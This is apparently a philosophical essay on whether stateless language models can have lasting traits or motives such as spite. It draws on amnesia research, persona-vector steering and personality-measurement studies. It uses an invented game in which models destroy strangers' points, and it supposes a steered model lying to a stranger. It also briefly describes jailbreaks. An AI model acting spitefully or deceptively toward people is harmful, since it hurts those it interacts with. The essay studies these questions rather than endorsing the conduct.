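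A system needs stakes, meaning that some of its internal conditions affect whether it can keep going. A robot's battery is an example, because the robot stops when the battery is empty, whatever anyone writes. A sentence in a prompt that describes a low battery usually isn't, because the model can ignore it or a later sentence can contradict it. Zare's point is about whether a condition actually constrains the system, so a system that worked entirely through text could have stakes if the text really limited what it could do next.

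Character also needs continuity. Zare points out that regret is about something one did, that "resentment carries a remembered injury", and that people become courageous by facing fear repeatedly. A system would have to register events as its own, give some more weight than others, and change its expectations and commitments as a result, which takes more than storing a transcript of events. Otherwise, it might respond well at each moment, but it couldn't become resentful, trustworthy or corrupt through what had happened to it.

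Finally, it needs a self-model, a structure that tracks and connects its abilities, commitments and history. Its values must be tied to this structure so that a new prompt can't simply replace them. Zare doesn't require the self-model to be conscious.

Zare holds that these conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for character, but concedes that their necessity is "argued rather than demonstrated".

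### How far the argument reaches

Zare's requirement of continuity fits loyalty and grudges well. A grudge that left no trace between meetings wouldn't be a grudge. The requirement fits resentment less well. A woman can resent her father for leaving before she was born, though she can't remember him leaving. Zare could reply that she grew up with the consequences and that the story became part of how she understands her life. That seems right about her, but it weakens the requirement from remembering the injury to knowing about it and being shaped by it. The man who slashes the driver's tyres is vengeful even though he only knows about the injury and hasn't been shaped by it.

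Zare may be right that people usually become brave by facing fear again and again, but this is a claim about how they acquire courage. They could forget every frightening thing they ever did and still be brave, provided that those experiences had changed them. So the past has to change a person, but they don't have to remember it. Training changes a language model in this way, and Zare agrees that it substantially alters a model's dispositions. The fact that a stateless model can't become braver through use therefore doesn't show that it lacks courage.

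Rudeness, cruelty and spite towards strangers don't seem to require continuity. Zare could say that even a steady tendency to cruel acts isn't yet character, because character is an integrated whole. This is a good definition, and it resembles Aristotle's demand that character be firm and unchangeable. But the three conditions would then define when a system has a character, not when a single trait word is true of it. Some people are reliably rude even though their values are muddled.

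Zare places some systems, such as robots organised around keeping themselves running, between today's language models and systems with full character. These systems have something at stake but no continuing history. They can have emotional states that are grounded in their own condition but confined to the situation that produced them. If pleasure can be one of those states, then under Zare's framework such a robot could enjoy hurting someone and remember nothing of it the next day.

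The requirement of stakes, on the other hand, bears directly on the doubt about whether a model loses anything by giving up 5 points. Zare suggests testing for stakes by giving an agent a budget that really runs out, such as a fixed number of tool calls (requests to outside programs), and seeing whether its plans change as the budget shrinks in a way that they don't when a prompt merely describes a shrinking budget. The money game could be changed so that destroying the stranger's points used up tool calls the model needed for a task it was otherwise trying hard to finish. It would then be much easier to believe that the model was making a real sacrifice. Neither test requires the model to remember an earlier session.

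### Knowing your traits without remembering your life

Cases of people who have lost their episodic memory bear on arguments about what character requires. The best known is that of a man researchers call K.C. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left him with widespread brain damage, including the near-complete loss of his hippocampus, which is essential for forming lasting memories of events. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer re-experience or imagine personal events from any part of his life. He kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, about the world and about himself, and his language, reasoning and short-term memory were intact.

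In a study of K.C.'s personality reported in 1993, the psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked K.C. to rate how well each adjective on a list described him, and asked K.C.'s mother to rate her son on the same list. According to Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom's *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996), K.C.'s two sets of ratings agreed 78% of the time, and his ratings agreed with his mother's 73% of the time.

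K.C. and his mother gave the same answer for 73% of the words, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. If each had said yes to a random 60% of the words, they would have agreed on about 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). On that assumption, 73% is still well above chance, so K.C. apparently knew a good deal about what he was like, even though he couldn't recall anything he had done.

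K.C. might have described himself differently with his memories intact. Klein and colleagues could test for such a difference in W.J., an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall, because her memory loss was temporary. Five days after the fall, she knew which classes she had taken in her first months at college and the names of her friends there, but she couldn't recall attending a class or doing anything with a friend. The researchers read her 24 ordinary words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to recall a related event from the past six months for each. She couldn't recall any, while three students without memory loss recalled events for 96% of the words.

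On the same day, W.J. rated how well 80 adjectives had described her since she came to college. She did it again four weeks later, when her memory had returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at .74, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was .78 for two women with no memory loss who also rated themselves four weeks apart, so getting her memories back made almost no difference to how W.J. described herself.

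She does not seem to have simply flattered herself on both occasions, since she accepted 19 unflattering words, such as "boring", and rejected 8 flattering ones, such as "polite". Her first ratings also correlated at .65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the couples in the comparison group.

A more serious possibility is that W.J. knew only what she had been like at school and assumed that she hadn't changed. To check this, the researchers had also asked her, while she was amnesic, to rate herself as she had been at school. Those ratings had a correlation of only .53 with her later ratings of herself at college, significantly below .74. So she seems to have known something about her college self in particular. This step has the weakest evidence in the study, however. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted,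 and a two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .09. Klein and colleagues also accept that W.J. might have drawn on older memories that she still had.

*Sameness and the self* describes a more extreme case. After a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen, D.B., aged 79, couldn't recall anything he had ever done. He too rated himself consistently on two occasions, and the daughter he lived with rated him similarly.

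Klein and colleagues propose that people store summaries of their own traits as facts, separately from memories of the events behind them, which would explain such results. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* argues instead that patients work out their answers through introspection. K.C., at least, couldn't have done this by picturing himself at a party and noticing what he would do, because he had lost the ability to imagine personal events.

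### Knowing a trait and having it

These studies all test whether people *know* their traits, not whether they have them. A man can be vain without knowing it. W.J.'s boyfriend mainly described how she had behaved before her fall. For evidence that a trait survives the loss of episodic memory, we need other people's descriptions of the patient after the loss. *Memory as Social Glue* describes one such patient, K.C., at 60 as very polite, cooperative and friendly, though rather reserved.

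K.C.'s reserve was new, since he and the people who knew him described his earlier self as a thrill-seeking extravert. Yet he seems to have learned what he had become. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* describes him as still largely able to update his knowledge of his traits. It contrasts him with K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had trouble both recalling events and adding new facts to her memory. Dementia changed K.R.'s personality, but her description of herself didn't change to match.

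K.C.'s reserve is a problem for a strict reading of Zare's continuity requirement. It can't have grown out of experiences he remembered as his own, because he had no such memories by the time he became reserved. If lasting reserve can be part of someone's character, then at least one part of character doesn't need remembered experience. Zare might answer that this reserve is a symptom of brain damage and not part of K.C.'s character. That is plausible for reserve but less so for K.C.'s politeness and friendliness, which we would surely count in anyone else's favour.

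A better reply uses a distinction that Zare takes from Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher. They argue that autobiographical memory rests on a more basic continuity in how a creature senses itself as it moves and perceives. K.C. presumably kept this continuity. So Zare could say that K.C. still meets the requirement at the more basic level, and that today's language models meet it at neither level. But this reply concedes that someone can have character without remembering his past.

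### Feelings and dislikes that outlast their causes

Knowing that one is friendly is very different from wanting something. Other evidence concerns what happens to people's emotions and preferences when they forget what caused them.

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied patients with severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that there were five patients and five people without memory loss. Both groups watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. They took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended, and rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, after the memory test and again about half an hour later.

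People without memory loss remembered about 30 details of each clip, while one patient with memory loss remembered none, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010). But the patients were still sad after the sad clips and happy after the happy ones. In two of them, the sadness hadn't faded at all by the end. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and couldn't recall any details of them, yet she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

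The emotions lasted 20 to 30 minutes after the films, according to Scientific American. Discover reports that all four patients who could remember nothing about the sad films still felt sad after the memory test, and that three still felt sad half an hour later. Five patients is a very small sample, though all five showed the effect. A later study found something similar in people with Alzheimer's disease.

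Feinstein suggested that the sadness lingered *because* the patients didn't know where it came from and so couldn't deal with it. One of them said of her bad moods, "I have to find out why". Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies fear, told National Geographic she was disappointed that the researchers hadn't tested this explanation, which they could easily have done by telling some patients why they were sad.

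These results offer only limited evidence about traits. Half an hour of sadness is a mood, and it isn't directed at anyone. If anger lasts in the same way, an amnesic man might stay angry after forgetting both an insult and the visitor who insulted him, and he might take it out on whoever was in the room. He would be hostile for a while but wouldn't hold a grudge, because nothing would connect his anger to the visitor.

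An older case comes closer to a lasting attitude towards one person. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific recollection of the pinprick. The injury caused her reluctance, but she couldn't hold it against him because she didn't remember it. A grudge normally has both a cause and a remembered reason, since the person who holds one can usually say what the other person did.

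In *Do Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome Patients Acquire Affective Reactions?* (1985), Marcia Johnson, Jung Kim and Gail Risse tested likes and dislikes more systematically in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The researchers showed them photographs of two men and told them an invented life story about each, one admirable and one discreditable. Weeks later, the patients could recall almost nothing of the stories, but most of them preferred the man from the admirable one. In another experiment, the patients came to like unfamiliar Korean melodies more after hearing them, much as people without amnesia did, though they were poor at recognising which ones they had heard.

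The preference for one of the men is the closest thing in this research to a persistent motivation. It lasted from one session to another, concerned a particular person, and didn't depend on the patients remembering the reason for it. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, concludes that people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and base decisions on it. But choosing between two photographs takes very little motivation. Nobody showed that the patients wanted the discreditable man to suffer, or that they thought about him between sessions.

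A full grudge could probably survive the loss of episodic memory too. K.C. still knew facts about his life from before the accident. If he had known that a cousin cheated him, he could have kept resenting the cousin and said why, even though he couldn't recall the event. Researchers don't seem to have tested this, but K.C.'s memory loss doesn't appear to rule it out.

### What these patients have that a stateless model lacks

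The studies of amnesia show that people can keep traits, moods and preferences without recalling the events behind them. But amnesia leaves a lot intact, and models have only some of it, so the studies don't show that a stateless model, which also recalls nothing, could have lasting motives.

Patients with amnesia resemble language models most closely in their general knowledge. K.C., like a language model, knew many facts without remembering how he had learned them. The resemblance is weaker for learning from new experience. Claparède's patient treated him differently after the pinprick, so the event had changed something in her nervous system. A stateless model tricked in one session would respond the same way to the same trick in the next, because it retains nothing between sessions.

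Habits and skills also continue to develop in people who can't recall practising them. *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease can still learn to waltz, and that musicians with the disease keep their skills for a long time. A man's ways of greeting people or losing his temper may similarly be habits that he can keep strengthening. A stateless model's habits may be just as firm, but they don't get firmer from one session to the next.

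Feinstein's patients may have stayed sad partly because their bodies were still in the state the films had produced, a possibility National Geographic mentions. Similarly, a person who forgets an insult may still have a racing heart. A stateless model has no comparable state to carry a mood from one session into the next.

The patients' brains also never stop working. K.C.'s brain was active throughout the time between Tulving's two tests. If he wanted something on both occasions, that activity may have sustained the desire, or his brain may have stored the desire in a structure that would have lasted without any activity. The difference hardly matters for K.C., who had both the activity and the structure, but it is important for a stateless model because the model has only the structure between sessions.

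These patients also had episodic memory for years before they were injured. Their later kindness or bad temper may have depended on experiences they could remember at the time. Their cases are therefore better evidence about whether someone can keep a trait without episodic memory than about whether anyone could form one without it. People who suffered the damage in infancy would be a closer comparison.

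Brain injuries can also change the traits that researchers want to follow. When doctors examined K.C. in 1986, they found him alert and cooperative but markedly apathetic, with flattened emotions. His accident had damaged his amygdala, which is important for emotion, as well as his hippocampus. His case therefore doesn't show that losing one's past makes one reserved, or that he was polite because he could recall no grievances. Klein and colleagues mention Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose personality changed profoundly after an injury to the front of his brain. With only a handful of patients, each with different damage, it is very hard to tell which changes come from memory loss and which come from the other effects of the injury.

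## What carries a trait when a model keeps no memory?

The first model doesn't run between sessions 12 and 13 of the money game, and when session 13 starts, it has no record of session 12. Yet it keeps destroying points at about the same rate. We can compare two of its sessions to see what might be responsible.

### Two runs of the same model

Four things determine what the model does in a session. The weights and any system prompt are the same every time. The user's input may vary, and the random draws that pick each token will almost certainly differ.

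During a session the model also produces activations, the numbers it computes at each layer to get from the text to the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe activations as temporary states that belong to one computation, in contrast to the more permanent weights. If the system prompt and the rules are identical in sessions 12 and 13, the activations also start out the same (apart from tiny differences between machines), so only the draws can make the sessions diverge.

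This is a problem for the idea that the first model briefly wished to harm in each of the 60 sessions but not in the other 140. Suppose the model answers with a single word. In every session it gives "destroy" a probability of 0.30, and a random draw then selects the word. All 200 sessions are identical up to that draw, so if a wish to harm came before the act in any of the 60, the same wish was present in the 140 where the model did nothing.

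The case is different if the model reasons in writing before it chooses. Early draws might lead it to write in some sessions that the game is a contest, and it then destroys the points 95% of the time. In other sessions it might write that it has nothing to gain, and it then destroys them 2% of the time. If it calls the game a contest in about 30% of sessions, the overall rate is still about 30% (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 0.30). But the activations now differ between sessions, so a wish could arise in some and not in others. We can't tell from the count of 60 which kind of model we have, but we might be able to tell from the written reasoning.

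The software can also remove chance by always choosing the most probable token. In the single-word version, the first model would then do nothing in all 200 sessions, because 0.70 is more than 0.30, and so would the second. They would look equally harmless, although the first still gives "destroy" fifteen times the probability that the second does.

An act can arguably be a model's own even when a random draw selects it. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an online essay on whether a chatbot lasts through a conversation, describes a person who lists several things he might do, gives each a probability, and commits himself to whatever a random sampler selects. If the sampler selects a walk, the walk is still his act. If his list gave hurting a stranger a 30% chance every morning, we would hold the list against him even on the days when he went for a walk. In a model, the weights produce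 the list.

### A lasting basis without a lasting motive

The weights are the basis of the first model's disposition, and they don't change while it is idle. So it is still disposed to destroy strangers' points when nobody is playing.

An activated motive can't last in the same way. If a wish to harm influenced what the model did in session 12, it must have been part of that session's processing, which is over. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, about beliefs, that a model's dispositional representations would be stored in its weights, while occurrent ones, those in use at the moment, would occur in its activations. If desires divide in the same way, any hostile wish in session 13 is a new one, however closely it resembles the earlier one.

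It is harder to say what carries a standing desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a view, which they call narrow dispositionalism, on which the weights could carry one. Their main statement of it comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The desire doesn't have to be active at the time. The first model could want strangers to lose points even while stored on a disk, provided that it is disposed to choose whatever it believes would effectively make them lose points. A fixed habit of choosing "destroy" wouldn't be enough, which is why the test with the broken command is worth running.

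Wide dispositionalism also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel's account of belief and the hedonic theory of desire are both examples. On the hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If a model can't feel anything, it has no desires on that theory, and it is at best a borderline case of a believer on Schwitzgebel's account.

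Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow view. They think an agent could act purely from duty, wanting to do what is right and taking no pleasure in it. They also argue that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. The second argument is weaker, since we might credit the aliens with desires partly because we would guess that creatures who behave like that probably feel something.

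The narrow view has its own problem. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though he didn't want to hear music or news and saw nothing good about a radio being on. Stalnaker's definition seems to imply that he wants the radios on, but many of us would say that he merely has an odd compulsion. The first model might have a similar compulsion about strangers' points. Chris Heathwood distinguishes a bare disposition to act from genuine attraction. As one way to apply this distinction to machines, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only when it arrives at the action by reasoning from its basic goals. Rote habits would then not count as genuine attraction, and neither would the first model's 60 acts if it produced the word "destroy" simply because that was the likeliest move in that sort of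 game.

We can also doubt whether a file of weights is disposed to do anything. A recipe for chilli sauce can stay the same for years, but the recipe isn't hot. We could answer that being run is part of the trigger, as being put in water is for sugar. And since both models run on the same software, the gap between 30% and 2% must come from their weights. But a difference between two recipes can also explain why one sauce is hotter, without making either recipe hot. So the weights can explain the conduct without being spiteful themselves.

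### The model, the machine, the conversation or the character

If the weights aren't spiteful, something that runs on them might be. A running instance, meaning a copy of the model at work on particular hardware, is a poor candidate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that often no single copy handles a whole conversation. A company may process one step in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He concludes that the friend or assistant users feel they are talking to is an illusion. He compares such a conversation to seeing a new doctor at each appointment, who is still a different person from the last doctor even with a full transcript of the previous visit.

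*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the second doctor has her own brain and her own past, and may differ from the first even in whether she had coffee that morning. A second copy of the model has only the same weights and conversation history as the first. That seems right, and it makes which machine runs the model fairly unimportant. If session 12 moved to a machine in another building halfway through, the move wouldn't matter to anyone investigating the model's spite.

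In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers thinks we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. He also rejects hardware instances, along with the abstract model, as what we talk to. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Similarly, many computers may store and update an online shopping cart, yet the customer deals with one cart throughout. Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, whether or not it really has the desire. This standard is easy to meet, so even a robot vacuum cleaner can have a quasi-desire to cross the carpet.

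If threads are the bearers of traits, the money game has 200 players who each play once. None of them lasts into a second session, so none can have a trait that lasts across episodes. In the single-word version, every thread had the same 30% chance of destroying the points until the draw. The 60 that destroyed them were no more disposed to do so beforehand than the other 140, so the result doesn't show that only those 60 were spiteful.

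After the draw, the threads can start to behave differently, because each now contains a record of what it did. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) call a trait stationary if the earlier part of an interaction doesn't affect it, and reflective if later behaviour mirrors earlier behaviour. They filled the start of a conversation with answers of varying harmfulness or truthfulness and measured what the model did next. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed about the same whatever came before, but it became less truthful after a long run of untruthful answers. GPT-3.5 and the older davinci model were less steady. These models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters here, because if spite were reflective, a thread that happened to harm its first stranger could become more hostile than the model usually is, and would stay that way until the session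 ended.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters a model simulates can have beliefs, desires and intentions, but leave open whether characters are conscious. These characters are person-like, with apparently stable ways of behaving and thinking. The paper takes its standard for mental states from Daniel Dennett, who holds that a thing has them if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour more efficiently, accurately and robustly than describing its physical parts or its design would. The paper doesn't defend this standard, so its conclusion depends on Dennett's theory.

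Their title refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man, Chuck, befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. The ball does nothing unless something pushes it, so attributing moods to it doesn't help predict what it will do. If Chuck's brother joined him and they separately guessed what Wilson would do next, there would be no reason to expect their guesses to agree. But two users of a chatbot can each predict whether it will refuse a request, see what it does, and correct their predictions in the same direction.

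Keeling and Street then have to explain why characters in a role-playing game don't also have minds. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who adores her. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her love of courtly order, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. The players' beliefs and wishes also explain what happens when one of them drops the act to argue about the rules. Adding minds for the two characters explains nothing that the players' minds don't already explain, so the queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

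A chatbot's character would be in the same position if the model behind it were a player like Roberta. Keeling and Street say that it isn't, partly because several models may produce one character, and partly because early evidence suggests that outside ordinary dialogue a model's output makes little psychological sense. This part of their case is the most open to challenge. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, behind all its performances. Such a model would be much closer to Roberta, and the spiteful character it played would no more be a mind than the queen is.

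Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they find the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model may have a hidden goal, or that each session may count as a separate agent. On the second view, the session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another session is writing.

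The two answers have opposite consequences for the money game. If each session is a separate agent, no hostility outlasts a session. If one goal drives the behaviour in all of them, a motive does last, but it may have nothing to do with strangers. The model may destroy points in 60 sessions because it inferred from the rules that their author wanted a fight. More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has weakened the objection itself somewhat. It reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict their behaviour well. Coherent beliefs don't show that a model has stable desires, though, and the paper leaves open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

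Whether a spiteful character lasts from session 12 to session 13 depends on how we count characters. Iago is malicious in every production of *Othello*, though nothing carries over from one performance to the next. In that sense, the same character could appear in all 60 sessions. But Keeling and Street are defending characters whose mental states build on one another, as when a user's early reprimand makes the character apologetic later on. None of the character's states in session 13 depend on what happened in session 12. Keeling and Street say that a profile stored in the weights is only a potential mind until a conversation realises it. On their view, the spiteful character's mind stops existing when the session ends, though the weights can produce another like it.

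The money game is weak evidence that a model has a character. Keeling and Street accept that if a user just tells a model to be a pirate, we can predict the stock pirate phrases from the instruction without supposing that the pirate has a mind. Similarly, we can predict the first model's play from the fact that it destroys the points 30% of the time, and attributing spite to it wouldn't improve the prediction. Attributing spite would be useful only if it also helped us predict other behavior, such as giving bad directions or writing cruel references.

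| Possible bearer | How long it lasts | Can it be spiteful across episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | As long as someone keeps the weights | Yes, if spite is a disposition |
| A running instance | As long as one machine runs one copy | Yes, but only because it has the model's weights |
| A conversation thread | One session | No |
| A character, counted afresh in each conversation | One session | No |
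| A character, counted like Iago | As long as the weights can produce it | Yes, but nothing it goes through in one session affects the next |

The model is the obvious place to locate a trait when forecasting what will happen to the next stranger, because it is the only candidate in the table that is certain to be present. Motives fit better with a thread or a character, since any reasoning about the stranger happens there. Both attributions can apply to one system, just as a theatre company can have a reliable tendency to put on cruel plays while the malice belongs to the characters and lasts only until the play ends.

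### What an instruction to be cruel does

So far the first model has had no system prompt. Suppose the experimenter now runs both models with three different system prompts. The results below are invented.

| System prompt | First model destroys | Second model destroys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% |
| "Be cruel to every stranger" | 97% | 96% |
| "Be fair to every stranger" | 1% | 1% |
| "Play however you like" | 55% | 2% |

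The two models differ very little when told to be cruel, so that instruction doesn't help us find out which is more spiteful. Both will harm a stranger when told to, but this seems more like obedience than cruelty.

Whether the instruction creates a trait depends on whether the trait belongs to the model or to the character. The second model would already have destroyed the points if someone had told it to be cruel, and this will still be true of it after the session, so the model hasn't changed. The character in the conversation, however, would not have existed without the instruction, and it is cruel from its first word. If the instruction arrives halfway through a friendly conversation, Keeling and Street's view of "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, may apply. When a jailbreak causes a sudden and radical change, they think it may be right to say that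 a new character has replaced the old one. A slow drift is more like a person changing over the years.

A system prompt can also make a trait look permanent. If a developer starts every session with "Be cruel to every stranger", customers will meet a cruel system every day. But the cruelty depends on both the weights and the prompt, and deleting that line would end it.

It is less clear whether such a system *wants* to hurt anyone. For agents that keep their goals in files, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for a desire is a written sentence stating it, as long as the program uses that sentence to decide what to do. One agent in a simulated town began with a description that included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. By that standard, the cruel prompt could give the system a desire to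 hurt strangers. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because a desire that came from a prompt would depend on someone else's instructions. But people get desires from instructions too, and a soldier ordered to hold a bridge may want very badly to hold it.

It is harder to tell why the soldier wants to do harm. Spite means harming someone for the sake of harming them, and a model that harms strangers in order to follow its prompt isn't doing that. A test from Ward and colleagues partly addresses this question. Roughly, a model intends an outcome if it changes its response when it learns that the outcome will happen anyway. For example, a model might tell a user who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance. It intended him to call one if it would suggest aspirin instead after learning that an ambulance was already coming. In the money game, the experimenter could announce that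 the stranger will lose 50 points whatever the model does. A model that was aiming at the loss would then keep its own 5 points, while one that only had a habit of writing "destroy" would continue to write it.

Random sampling alone can change a response, so she would have to compare rates over many sessions. Suppose the rate under the cruel prompt fell from 97% to 4%. That would be good evidence that the model was aiming at the stranger's loss, but an obedient model and a spiteful one would both show this drop. To tell them apart, she could withdraw the instruction mid-session and see whether the harm stops.

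Unless the first model shows signs of a hostile wish while it is instructed to be fair, it is safer to say that the instruction sets different conditions, in which the model is disposed to behave well, than that it masks the trait. The instruction does resemble a mask, since the model's rate drops to 1% and returns to 30% as soon as the prompt is removed. But packing leaves a glass exactly as it was, while a prompt affects the model's activations from the start and may keep any hostile wish from forming. Similarly, a man who is bad-tempered at work and cheerful on holiday isn't necessarily suppressing anything on holiday. "Mask" would be a more natural description if the model wrote that it would love to ruin the stranger and then held back, or if it left the points alone but gave him poor advice.

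The prompt "Play however you like" comes closest to revealing something about the first model itself. It doesn't ask for harm, and the second model behaves as before, so the rise to 55% must be due to the first model. Even this prompt isn't neutral, because the model may take it as a hint that somebody expects mischief. An empty system prompt isn't neutral either. Developers train a model to play a default assistant unless told otherwise, so the original 30% is the rate for that character.

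Ward and colleagues define traits without reference to revealing or masking. Their trait measure is a function that takes a set of inputs and responses and returns a score, and a trait is a particular score. A model has the trait consistently, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its scores stay close to that value, as measured by the average squared gap. The result depends on how many sessions go into each score. If the experimenter scores the first model in batches of 200 sessions, the typical gap from 0.30 is only about 0.03, so the model very consistently has a destruction score of 0.30. If she scores one session at a time, every score is 0 or 1 and the typical gap is about 0.46, so the same model counts as erratic.

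On this definition, the four rows of the table are just four scores for four ranges of inputs, and there is no further fact about which one shows what the model is really like. The advantage is that the definition requires no claims about hidden motives, which is what Ward and colleagues wanted. But we also can't use it to distinguish a model that has lost a hostile tendency from one in which something is blocking that tendency, because the difference is in what produces the scores.

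### Changing the basis

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the second model on thousands of games in which a player ruins harmless strangers, and the model then destroys the points in 60% of sessions, even with no system prompt. The cruel prompt could have produced a higher rate, but only while it was in the context window. After fine-tuning, every new session starts from the altered weights, so the behavior can't be removed by deleting a prompt.

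Whether the second model has become spiteful, or at least harmful, depends on what "the second model" refers to. If it is the name of a product, the product's character has changed. If it refers to a particular set of weights, those weights are still harmless in last month's backup, and the developer has put a different model in their place. This difficulty doesn't arise with people, because nobody has a copy of themselves from before they became spiteful.

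Fine-tuning in the other direction is harder to interpret. If more training brings the first model down from 30% to 1%, it may have removed whatever produced the hostile moves, or it may have added a reluctance that usually overrides it. Raphaël Millière, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, argues that current training of this kind is shallow and gives models behavioural tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. If he is right, we should often suspect the second explanation. One check is how easily the old behaviour returns. The tendency was probably still there if an unusual prompt or a few dozen new examples bring the rate back to 30%, and probably gone if that takes as much training as it would to make a harmless model hostile.

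### Looking for the trait inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trait's basis directly. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) searched two fairly small open models for internal directions that correspond to traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, a language model wrote pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with questions that might bring the trait out. The researchers recorded the tested model's activations while it answered under both kinds of prompt, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting list of numbers a persona vector.

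Suppose a model had only two activations at some layer, and they averaged (3, 1) in evil answers and (1, 2) in good ones. The vector for evil would be the difference, (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is writing. Adding half of it to activations of (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the evil average. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

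When Chen and colleagues steered a model towards evil, its answers became more malicious, and they got similar results for the other two traits, so a trait's direction can affect conduct. They also found that when fine-tuning made a model show more of a trait, its activations had usually shifted along that trait's direction. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes something inside the model that we can identify independently of its scores. Keeling and Street mention later work that found the default assistant also corresponds to such a direction.

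Finding a direction for evil in a model is still far from showing that the model has evil desires. The harmless second model would presumably have such a direction too, since it also behaves differently when told to be cruel. The two models could differ in how far their activations lie along that direction in an ordinary session, and in what moves them along it. The method also begins with models that are following instructions to act evil, so it may pick out something like "talking as a villain would". Similarly, a novelist's brain may well be in a special state when she writes a murderer's lines, even though she doesn't want anyone dead.

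We could find out more by combining steering with the earlier tests. Suppose the experimenter steers the second model towards evil and tells it that the "destroy" command is broken. If it starts lying to the stranger about the rules, and stops when it is told that he will lose the points anyway, then whatever she has amplified guides its choice of means, as a desire does. If it only makes menacing remarks and keeps typing the broken command, she has probably amplified only a style of speech. Even in the first case, only the weights would remain after the session, so the next stranger would meet an unsteered model unless she steered it again.

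## Do language models show steady traits, and are there motives behind them?

The money game assumes that the first model destroys points at a steady rate, but real models may be less regular. Most researchers who have looked for steady traits in language models have used personality questionnaires, and a few have observed what models choose and do.

### How far the answers move

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a test framework called PERSIST to collect over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In most experiments the software always chose the most probable token, so any variation had to come from changes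 to the prompt. The researchers put the questions in 250 orders and reworded each one in 100 ways. They also gave the models characters to play, switched written reasoning on and off, and kept or removed the earlier questions and answers.

Reordering the questions alone changed the models' answers. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation was above 0.3 points. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the largest models' answers varied noticeably but not greatly.

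Averaging should reduce this variation. The Short Dark Triad has nine statements for each trait, and if the nine answers varied independently, the average for a trait would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 (0.3 divided by the square root of 9). But they may not vary independently. The order of the statements matters only because the model's earlier answers are still in its context window, so one unusual answer near the start could shift many later ones in the same direction.

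Larger models gave steadier answers. They also tended to rate themselves closer to the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary, and Tosato and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the improvement. Keeping the conversation history made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent but made the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Rewording the questions made those four models' answers vary more than reordering the questions did.

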